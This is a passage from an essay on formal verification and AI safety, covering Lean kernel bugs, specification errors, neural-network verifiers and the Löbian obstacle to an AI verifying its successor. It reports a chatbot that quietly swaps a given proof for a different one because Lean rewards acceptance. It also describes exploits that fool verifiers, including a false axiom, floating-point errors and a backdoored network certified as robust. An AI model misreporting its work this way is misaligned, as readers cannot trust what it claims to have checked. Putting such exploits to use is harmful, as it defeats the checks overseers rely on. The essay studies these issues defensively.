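The clean result for the verified code is encouraging but provides little evidence about the proofs, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem. The proofs concern whether decompression recovers the right data, and a program can get this wrong without any memory error.

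The security company Trail of Bits published the second discovery in September 2026, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. One of Lean's functions extracts part of a string. For one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean has a command, `native_decide`, that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits combined the two answers to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

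The kernel correctly checked that the proof followed from its axioms, but one of those axioms was false. Lean lists the axiom when a user asks what the theorem depends on, so a recipient can refuse any proof that uses it. This check does not protect a compiled program. If a payment gate used the faulty function, the running gate could behave differently from the way its theorem describes. Lean's developers corrected the mismatch within five days.

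Someone checking a proof can reduce the risk from the runtime by running con-ron as well as con-leche. According to de Moura, `lake check --paranoid` also runs a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which stops the program when it detects corrupted memory instead of letting it continue to a wrong answer.

### Proofs about the machine code

A proof about the finished machine code makes it unnecessary to trust the compiler. The developers of seL4 first proved their C code correct in Isabelle. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) notes that they then linked it to the machine code by translation validation, which proves that one compiler output matches its source. The compiler may have bugs, as long as they did not affect this output. The seL4 proofs still assume that some assembly and start-up code is correct.

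Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT went further in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Their framework, MachCSL, lets them prove theorems about a binary running on a detailed model of a computer with RISC-V processors. They applied it to the xv6 operating system, whose 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 instructions. The model includes eight processor cores, shared memory, a disk and power failures, and the proof covers the start-up code. They proved, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages.

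AI agents wrote most of the proof, about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 180 for each instruction. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The proof does not depend on trusting the compiler. If the compiler had inserted a back door that let a user's program corrupt the kernel's memory, no correct proof of the theorem would exist. However, the theorem does not cover leaks of information from one process to another, so a back door that only leaked data might go unnoticed.

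### Chips and flipped bits

These proofs assume that the chip behaves like its model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model, so the assumption can fail even when the manufacturer makes no mistake. Their model also limits how processors may reorder reads and writes to shared memory, and the theorems do not apply to a chip that reorders them more freely.

Verification can extend into the chip's design. Myreen describes Silver, a small processor that Andreas Lööw designed and proved correct in HOL4. The theorems for CakeML programs on Silver reach down to a description of its circuits in Verilog, a hardware design language. But a factory still has to turn the design into a physical object, and as Fetzer argued in 1988, no proof can establish that it did so correctly.

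Even a perfectly made chip can suffer a random fault, such as a stray particle changing a stored 0 to a 1. Rerunning the check on another computer protects against this effectively, because a random fault in one machine does not make the same fault more likely in the other. Suppose a fault turns a rejection into an acceptance in one run in a million. Two separate runs would then both fail this way about once in $10^{12}$ attempts.

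If a bit flips in the stored proof file instead, both runs read the same damaged file. A correct checker still accepts the file only if it contains a valid proof, so the recipient just has to confirm that the proof is of the right theorem.

A design flaw, by contrast, is present in every copy of a chip. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, and a second Pentium would have made the same errors. The second run should therefore use a processor of a different design, ideally from another manufacturer. Wheeler recommends the same precaution against attacks hidden in a processor or operating system.

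Rerunning the checker does not protect the payment gate, which has to work correctly for years after the check. If the gate's stored total is 200 and the bit worth 128 flips, the total becomes 72, and the gate will approve another 128 dollars. The company could run two gates on different hardware and release a payment only if both approve it. The gate with the correct total would then reject the extra payment.

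## Checking that the theorem says what was meant

The payment gate can overspend even if the kernel, the compiler and the processor all work perfectly, because the kernel will accept a correct proof about a program that differs from the one the company runs.

The gate's proof treats the total as an ordinary integer. Suppose the real program stores it in eight bits, so that sums above 255 wrap round. The total is 190 and the agent requests 70:

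$$190 + 70 = 260 \equiv 4 \pmod{256}$$

The program compares 4 with 200, approves the payment and stores 4 as the new total. The agent has now spent 260 dollars, and the gate will approve more payments. The theorem about integers is still true, and the kernel correctly accepted its proof.

One might try to repair the theorem by restating it for the stored total, $s_n$. The new theorem, $s_n \le 200$ for every $n$, is easy to prove, because the gate never stores anything larger. It is also useless, since it holds while the agent overspends. The theorem has to be about money. Let $P_n$ be the exact sum of the payments approved among the first $n$ requests, however large that sum is. The company needs

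$$P_n \le 200 \quad \text{for every } n \text{ and every sequence of requests}$$

This is false for the eight-bit program, since requests for 190 and 70 give $P_2 = 260$. Anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck at the approval step and discover the bug.

A corrected gate approves a request $r$ only if $r \le 200 - s_n$. The invariant is now that $s_n = P_n$ and $P_n \le 200$. Both parts hold at the start, when both totals are 0. The subtraction cannot wrap around, because $s_n$ is at most 200. If the gate approves $r$, then $s_n + r$ is at most 200, which fits in eight bits, so the stored total still equals the exact sum. If the gate refuses $r$, neither total changes. At a total of 190, only 10 dollars remain, so the gate refuses the request for 70.

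The new theorem still assumes that the number the gate checks is the number the bank pays. If other software truncated a request for 300 dollars to eight bits on its way to the gate, the gate would receive 44. A gate that refuses every request also satisfies $P_n \le 200$, so a company that wants its agent to buy anything also needs a theorem that the gate approves every request for which $P_n + r \le 200$.

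### Buzzard's four questions

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this problem "specification risk" and leave it to the human. On the Xena blog in November 2026, Kevin Buzzard put it at the head of four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem, particularly if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
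4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software such as comparator can largely handle the last three. For a quick check, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends printing the axioms a theorem depends on, which also shows whether the author skipped a step with the command `sorry`.

Whether the statement is the right one is a question for a person. Buzzard gives a Lean definition named `FermatsLastTheorem`, which says that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$,

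$$n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, but the definition looks correct and compiles. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too *weak* is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier. If somebody excluded 0 but wrote $n=3$ instead of $n \ge 3$, Lean would accept a proof of only that case, which mathematicians settled long before the full theorem.

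Buzzard counted 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with some Lean code. (DeMillo and Lipton's figure of 162 was for manuscripts with Lean-checked proofs.) In about 38 of the 290, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. Comparator would not reveal this if the challenge file stated the same corollary, because it only compares the proof with the statement it receives.

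Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Buzzard describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every such group belongs to a certain list. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group, since the theorem would then be false, but it is no evidence against a definition that is too broad. For example, the theorem would be trivial if the list included "any other simple group".

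Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of the files, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. In most of a further twenty discrepancies, as with the payment gate, the file proved something about its own definition, while the page described the real thing that the definition stood for. The counts are rough because AI agents did the reading.

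### Translating prose into Lean

An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can also change the proof's meaning. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper along with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results.

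Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean code and the paper differ. In one lemma, the paper controls the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$ and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds on a pressure term by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the main theorem and do not say that the paper is wrong, but they argue that Lean has not checked the paper's own proof of the theorem.

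They explain the cause with a small example. The polynomial $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave a chatbot a proof of this that wrongly factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. An AI that succeeds whenever Lean accepts its proof has an incentive to repair or replace the argument it was given.

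A reader who needs only the main theorem can ignore the differences, but one who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate cannot cite the Lean check for it. Likewise, if the gate's supplier sends a manual with the proof, the company can rely on the proof for the 200-dollar limit but not for anything else in the manual.

A mistranslated *statement* is worse. In another of their examples, a textbook defines $m$ as the smallest natural number for which $x+y=m$ has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, since $x=m$, $y=0$ is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore makes $m$ equal to 0, and Lean can then accept proofs about a number that the textbook failed to define.

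Such errors occur on a large scale. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Its paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had formal versions. Jack McCarthy looked through that book's translations and found none without a fatal error. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AIs.

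They also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation is. They consider an infinite list of polynomials, each defining a number the way the textbook did. For polynomials with ten or more variables, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the number exists, even if it can look up which programs halt. The problem gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated. They conclude, informally, that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

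The theorem is correct, but like Rice's theorem, it rules out only a method that works for every case. Bastounis and colleagues show in one line that the number in their own example does not exist, and a person reading one safety theorem likewise has only one case to check.

The result also depends on requiring the translator to refuse whenever the number does not exist. A translator could instead include existence in the statement by saying "there is a smallest such $m$, and it has the following property". Bertrand Russell analysed phrases such as "the present King of France" this way in 1905. If there is no such number, the translated statement is false and has no proof, so nobody is misled. The translator does not have to know whether the number exists, just as Mathlib could state the Riemann hypothesis without a proof of it.

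### Bugs around verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for gaps between theorems and running software in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In these systems, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to stay in agreement. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and running it while tools duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and caused other faults.

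| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was always true at that point. |
| Verification tools | 3 | When IronFleet's prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed, even if the program was wrong. |
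| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The result for the protocols is impressive because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But the location of the bugs is consistent with the fault later found in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems about it. The code at the boundary was also short, typically a few hundred lines, so testing it thoroughly is realistic.

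The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Its code carried out each request only once, even if it received duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they were proving. The payment gate's theorem has the same gap. If the network delivers one 80-dollar request twice, the company presumably wants to pay once, but the theorem allows the gate to pay 160 dollars.

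That experiment is also a good way to test a specification. We deliberately damage the program and check whether the proof still succeeds. If we remove the gate's limit, the proof fails, as it should. But it still succeeds if we make the gate refuse everything, which shows that the specification never required the gate to approve anything. Fonseca and colleagues automated such changes and also tried to prove consequences of the specification. From IronFleet's specification, they derived that a counter could reach any value after a single operation, a behavior nobody would have wanted.

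The need for such tests grows as AI systems write specifications too. *VerusEval* (2026) evaluates AI-written specifications for Rust programs on more than whether a verifier accepts them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

IronFleet's developers at least knew what a network can do to a packet. It is much harder to state what can happen when an AI system gives medical advice or runs a business. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework for such cases. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. The framework has three components:

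- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

Verifying the gate hardly requires a world model, because its specification covers only requests and approvals. A specification such as "the system's advice never harms anyone" covers what happens after the advice is given, so the verifier needs some description of people and their circumstances.

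One objection is that nobody can write either the model or the specification for an open environment. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is difficult to specify, because it has disputed borderline cases and whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world. A specification could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. They suggest using proxies that are easier to specify, and different specifications for different uses, such as a limit on how dangerous the molecules from an automated drug-discovery system may be.

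They give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a system with a proof of safety for $n$ steps is actually safe throughout with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees only about 37% after a thousand steps. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, it guarantees 99.9%. The formula is right, but somebody has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from observations, and there are none for situations that have never occurred.

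They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

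Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. This is true, and a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that they will be accurate enough to support a strong guarantee.

They recommend that the model leave human behaviour open by listing a range of things people might do, so that the verifier has to show the system is safe for all of them. The payment gate's theorem treats the agent this way, which works because the gate can enforce its limit whatever the agent does. But if a model allows people to do anything with a chatbot's advice, some of them will misuse it, and "nobody comes to harm" will be unprovable. The modeller then has to exclude some behaviour, and the guarantee fails if people do behave that way.

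The closest working systems from 2026 have much narrower aims. The LEANGUARD monitor uses an exact policy as its specification but does not model the customers. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof about xv6 uses a detailed world model, but it covers only a single computer. Both are useful, but neither brings the open-environment problem closer to a solution than it was in 2024.

### Does checking specifications start a second regress?

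A formal check of a specification needs a further specification to compare it with. For example, the developers of an online shop could assume the specification of a system like IronFleet and try to prove that their program never charges a customer twice. The proof would fail if that specification allowed duplicate requests, which would expose the gap. But someone would still have to ask whether "never charges a customer twice" is the right requirement. Fonseca and colleagues recommend this kind of check and acknowledge that it leaves the top specification unchecked.

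The sequence stops when a person reads a specification and judges that it describes what they want. For the gate, one proof can show that the eight-bit program keeps exact totals, and another that exact totals never exceed 200. Each step replaces a statement about code with one closer to what the company cares about, until a manager who has never seen the code can read the result. Like a kernel, the final specification has to be correct, but nobody needs to have proved it.

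But it is a weaker stopping point than a kernel. Thousands of people rely on the same kernel, while a specification is often new and has few readers. There is also no formal definition of what the company wants, and the company may not have decided whether a refund restores part of the allowance, or whether the limit is for a month or forever. Someone who reads the theorem carefully may have to go back and ask.

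A contributor to Rute and Olšák's online discussion favoured challenge files that import only Mathlib, so that readers have a clear target built on definitions many people have examined. Two people can also write the specification separately and try to prove that their versions agree. If one limited the stored total and the other limited the money paid, the proof would fail for the original eight-bit gate and they would find the overflow. Both could still forget about duplicate requests, much as Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes on the same inputs.

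Before anyone can prove that an AI system "never gives harmful advice" and check that the theorem says what was meant, somebody has to write a version of that requirement that is precise enough to prove and short enough for people to judge. A proxy, such as a list of forbidden drug doses, meets both conditions. Whether following the list prevents harm is a medical question that requires evidence about patients.

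## Checking proofs about neural networks

Engineers can already state some requirements on neural networks exactly, though "never gives harmful advice" is too vague to prove. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible instructions. An engineer can require, for example, that a score stay within certain limits whenever the other aircraft is in a certain position. Programs called neural-network verifiers try to prove such claims about the trained network itself.

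### What a network verifier proves

A neural network is a long formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up, and usually applies a simple function to the sum, most often the ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

The verifier receives a network $N$, a region $X$ of possible inputs and a set $B$ of bad outputs. It tries to prove that

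$$N(x) \notin B \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For an image classifier, $X$ might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range at each pixel, and $B$ every output that assigns a label other than the photo's. If the claim is false, the verifier can report a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If the claim is true, the user needs a certificate, for the same reason they need one when a SAT solver reports "unsatisfiable".

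Weighted sums are linear, and computers can quickly decide whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. The ReLU is harder because its graph bends at 0, so the verifier splits it into two linear cases: active, where $x \ge 0$ and $y = x$, and inactive, where $x \le 0$ and $y = 0$.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, but the verifier can skip nearly all of them. If a ReLU's input is positive throughout the region, only the active case can occur. If the verifier finds a contradiction after a few splits, it can also rule out every combination that includes those splits.

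### A certificate for one ReLU

Suppose $y = \max(0,x)$ and $x \le 1$. We want to rule out $y \ge 2$, which we write as $-y \le -2$ so that every inequality uses $\le$.

In the active case, $y = x$ gives $y - x \le 0$. Adding this to $x \le 1$ and $-y \le -2$ gives

$$(y-x) + x - y \;\le\; 0 + 1 - 2, \quad \text{or} \quad 0 \le -1$$

In the inactive case, $y \le 0$. Adding $-y \le -2$ gives

$$y - y \;\le\; 0 - 2, \quad \text{or} \quad 0 \le -2$$

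Both results are false, so $y$ cannot be 2 or more. The certificate only has to list the cases and the inequalities to add in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that adding the inequalities in each case gives a false statement about numbers.

Sometimes an inequality must be multiplied by a positive number before the variables cancel. Farkas' lemma says that this method always works for linear constraints. If we write the constraints as $Av \le b$, where $v$ is the list of variables, they have no solution exactly when there is a list of multipliers $w \ge 0$ such that

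$$w^{\mathsf T}A = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w^{\mathsf T}b < 0$$

The checker relies only on the easy half of the lemma. If some $v$ satisfied all the constraints, multiplying and adding them would give $0 = w^{\mathsf T}Av \le w^{\mathsf T}b < 0$, which is impossible. The harder half guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give an example with two ReLUs. The inputs are $x_1$, between 2 and 3, and $x_2$, between −1 and 1. The network computes $f = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and then $y = \max(0, -2f)$. To prove that $y$ is never between 0.25 and 0.5, their certificate uses three cases:

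- If the first ReLU is inactive, then $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$. But $x_1$ is at least 2 and $x_2$ is at most 1, so the difference is at least 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, then $y = 0$, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, then $-2(x_1 - x_2) \ge 0$. Multiplying the bounds on $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 2 shows that the left side is at most −2.

A shorter proof needs no cases. Since $f$ is never negative, $-2f$ is never positive, so $y$ is always 0. Verifiers look for such shortcuts because they can avoid a huge number of splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that the certificate records each shortcut as a lemma with its own multipliers.

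### Checking certificates from a real verifier

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, a widely used verifier, and tested it on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported no counterexample for 113 of the 180 questions. The certificates for these contained more than 1.46 million final cases, and the checker rejected 77 of them, which affected 16 proofs. They then gave the 77 cases to cvc5, a more precise solver, which confirmed each in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right. Rounding probably caused the errors in its certificates.

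Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than finding them. But Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs of their steps. Marabou also simplifies each question before it starts recording a proof, so checking the certificate would not catch a mistake in the simplification. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), only some of the verifier's features were compatible with certificates at that point.

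*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results. Rounding could make the checker accept a sum that isn't contradictory. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) replaced this checker with one that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved that it applies Farkas' lemma correctly, that the two cases of a ReLU cover every solution, and that its rules for lemmas are valid. They did not combine these results into a proof that the checker never accepts a wrong certificate, leaving that for later work.

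The exact checker took about 106 seconds on average to check each of 90 certificates about a robot-navigation network, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier. Con-leche's speed on Lean proofs suggests that a verified checker does not have to be 2,000 times slower.

Certificate size may be a more lasting problem. It depends heavily on the number of splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. As with SAT refutations, nobody knows whether every true claim has a certificate of polynomial length.

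### How often verifiers are wrong

The best evidence about verifiers' mistakes comes from a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 verifiers and 3,373 questions in the main track. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers usually did not know the true answer, so they accepted a claim that a network was safe unless another verifier produced a valid counterexample.

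Eight of the 13 verifiers received at least one penalty. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. These totals combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so they overstate how often verifiers reported an unsafe network as safe. Agate's developer attributes part of its total to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

Some of the questions were designed to catch false claims of safety. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at 206 chosen points while behaving well on most other inputs. Verifiers usually begin with a quick search for counterexamples, and the training was meant to hide the chosen points from this search. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that every question in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any report of safety probably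 revealed a bug. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the 60 questions of this kind, and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty.

Another benchmark turns SAT formulas into networks, so the organisers know each answer from the formula. Four verifiers answered all 100 questions correctly in 2026. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, received 14 penalties.

A verifier can get full points for a false claim of safety when nobody knows the correct answer. A verifier called ACT reported that all 200 claims about two small vision transformers were true, while the next best verifier, α,β-CROWN, could prove only 123. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's creators had removed most images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT received penalties on other benchmarks, and without certificates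 nobody can easily check its 200 answers.

Some verifiers report results without attempting a proof. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its author calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". In the results table, its 204 "unsat" answers look the same as another verifier's proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal.

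Certificates would also help users decide whether to trust Vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It finished second and received no penalties, which is a good record, but it comes from the same incomplete test as ACT's 200 answers.

### When a network rounds its numbers

A certificate can be perfectly correct and still describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Consider a network with one ReLU,

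$$y = \max(0,\; x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216$$

In exact arithmetic, $y = x$ whenever $x$ is between 0 and 3, so $y$ never exceeds 3. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart. If $x = 3$, the sum 16,777,219 rounds to 16,777,220, and the network outputs 4. The eight-bit payment gate's proof and program also used different arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors systematically. Their method efficiently finds inputs to an already trained network that violate a verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that make another kind of verifier give wrong answers. Dániel Zombori and colleagues (2021) hid a backdoor in a network that a verifier then certified as robust. Rounding errors therefore matter most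 when the supplier of the network may be dishonest.

An exact checker such as Desmartin and colleagues' protects against rounding errors in the verifier, but not in the network. To account for the network's rounding, the verifier has to model it exactly or allow a large enough margin for it, as Jia and Rinard recommend. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which finished third in 2026, accounts for rounding on ordinary processors.

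The competition's organisers have the same trouble when they check counterexamples. Earlier rules let a counterexample miss the specification by a small amount, so one verifier could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. If its output missed by 0.0001 or less, the verifier received full points, but the organisers did not count the result as evidence against another verifier's claim of safety. The reference program used to check these cases also rounds its numbers, so a different program might give a different result.

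### How large the networks are

The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on five of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Scores satisfy a given condition in a given range of situations | 139 true, 47 false |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same when certain pixels change slightly | 18 true |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 | 123 true, 77 unresolved |
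| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Label stays the same throughout a box around a sentence and its paraphrases | 418 true, 662 false |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays within its limits | 6 true, 6 false |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16 but only 62% of those about vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. The size of the input region matters, and so does the number of ReLUs that can be either active or inactive within it. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that more of their ReLUs need splitting, which makes them harder to verify even though they compute the same functions as before.

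Transformers also contain curved functions. Splitting these into two cases does not make them linear, so the certificates from Isac and colleagues do not cover them.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the 2026 competition labelled 83.5% of small test photos correctly. For 66.0% of the photos, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would not change if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even on six networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unresolved after 1,000 seconds on each.

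All these results rely on trusting α,β-CROWN. The certificate experiments by Isac, Desmartin and their colleagues used much smaller networks.

### Large language models

The sentence classifiers in the table take their input from a language model, which the proofs do not cover. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point, and a small network classifies it. One of the small networks is meant to recognise people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is for medical questions. Each box in the benchmark surrounds the points for generated paraphrases of one sentence. The verifier tried to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label.

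A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Also, a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 false claims do not show that people could fool the classifier 662 times.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, while some current models have thousands of times as many. The paper's method is meant to show that a finding about the model's attention heads (the parts that combine information from different words), made on one input, also holds for nearby inputs. When the numbers representing the input could change by at most 0.001, the method certified 47.9% of its test cases in the model's second layer, compared with 0.2% for CROWN, an established method.

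This is a large improvement, but such small changes would not normally turn one word into another, so the result provides little evidence about rephrased prompts.

Nobody appears to have proved a general safety claim about every response a current large language model might give. Faster verifiers would make it easier to check models this large, but someone would still have to define unsafe outputs precisely. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI also require such a definition.

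### Proving the network or the software around it

Ladner and colleagues write that traditionally designed systems have long been verified successfully, but that verifying neural networks is still an open problem. People who write a payment gate can choose a rule that makes its proof easy. Training sets a network's weights so that it performs well on examples, but nothing ensures that the weights follow a rule a person could use in a proof, so the verifier has to work through bounds and cases.

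The resulting theorems also cover fewer cases. The payment gate's limit holds for every possible sequence of requests, whereas a typical theorem about an image classifier covers only small changes to one photo. A new photo will almost certainly differ from that one by more than the theorem allows.

For these reasons, a company that can express its requirement as a limit on actions should usually prove the surrounding software correct. But sometimes the requirement is that the network's answers be correct. No short program can check whether a network has correctly recognised a stop sign in a photo, so the surrounding software cannot reject the wrong answers. A theorem that small changes to the photo don't change the network's answer at least rules out some errors.

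The control systems in the table combine the two approaches. A network labels each state of a machine as safe or unsafe, and the verifier has to show that every state labelled safe is within the machine's limits and leads to another state labelled safe. If so, a machine that starts in such a state will stay within its limits, by the same induction as for the payment gate. The network supplies the invariant, and nobody has to understand how the network works. So far this has worked for systems whose state can be described by two to six numbers. The proof also assumes that the model of the machine's movements is accurate.

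A certificate for a network applies to one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the verifier has to find a new proof, and it may not find one even if the new network is better. By contrast, the company can replace the agent behind its payment gate without needing a new proof for the gate.

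## Letting an AI verify its own successor

Now suppose the company replaces the payment gate with a rule that its AI agent must prove an action is safe before taking it. One possible action is to build a better agent and hand over to it. To do this, the old agent has to prove that everything the new one does will be safe.

An AI cannot verify its successor by predicting and checking each action, because a useful successor will find actions its builder never thought of. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call this the Vingean principle in *Understanding Trust*. The builder has to rely instead on general facts about how its successor makes decisions. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares about this kind of reasoning.

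*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, shows why an AI cannot verify its successor just by relying on the fact that the successor also acts only on proofs. This obstacle follows from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955, whereas Yampolskiy's regress depends on a demand that nobody has to accept.

### Löb's theorem

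Suppose both agents use the theory $T$, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". From the successor's source code, the old agent can prove that the successor does $b$ only if $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b)$. It needs to conclude that $b$ is safe, so it needs

$$\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(b) \quad \text{for every action } b$$

The reflection principle for $T$ is the assumption that whatever $T$ proves is true. It includes $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$, where $\Box\varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Anyone who relies on $T$ presumably believes this principle. But Löb's theorem states that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. $T$ can therefore prove the reflection principle only for statements that it already proves.

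The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for Peano arithmetic and the usual stronger theories:

- (a) If $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\Box\varphi$.
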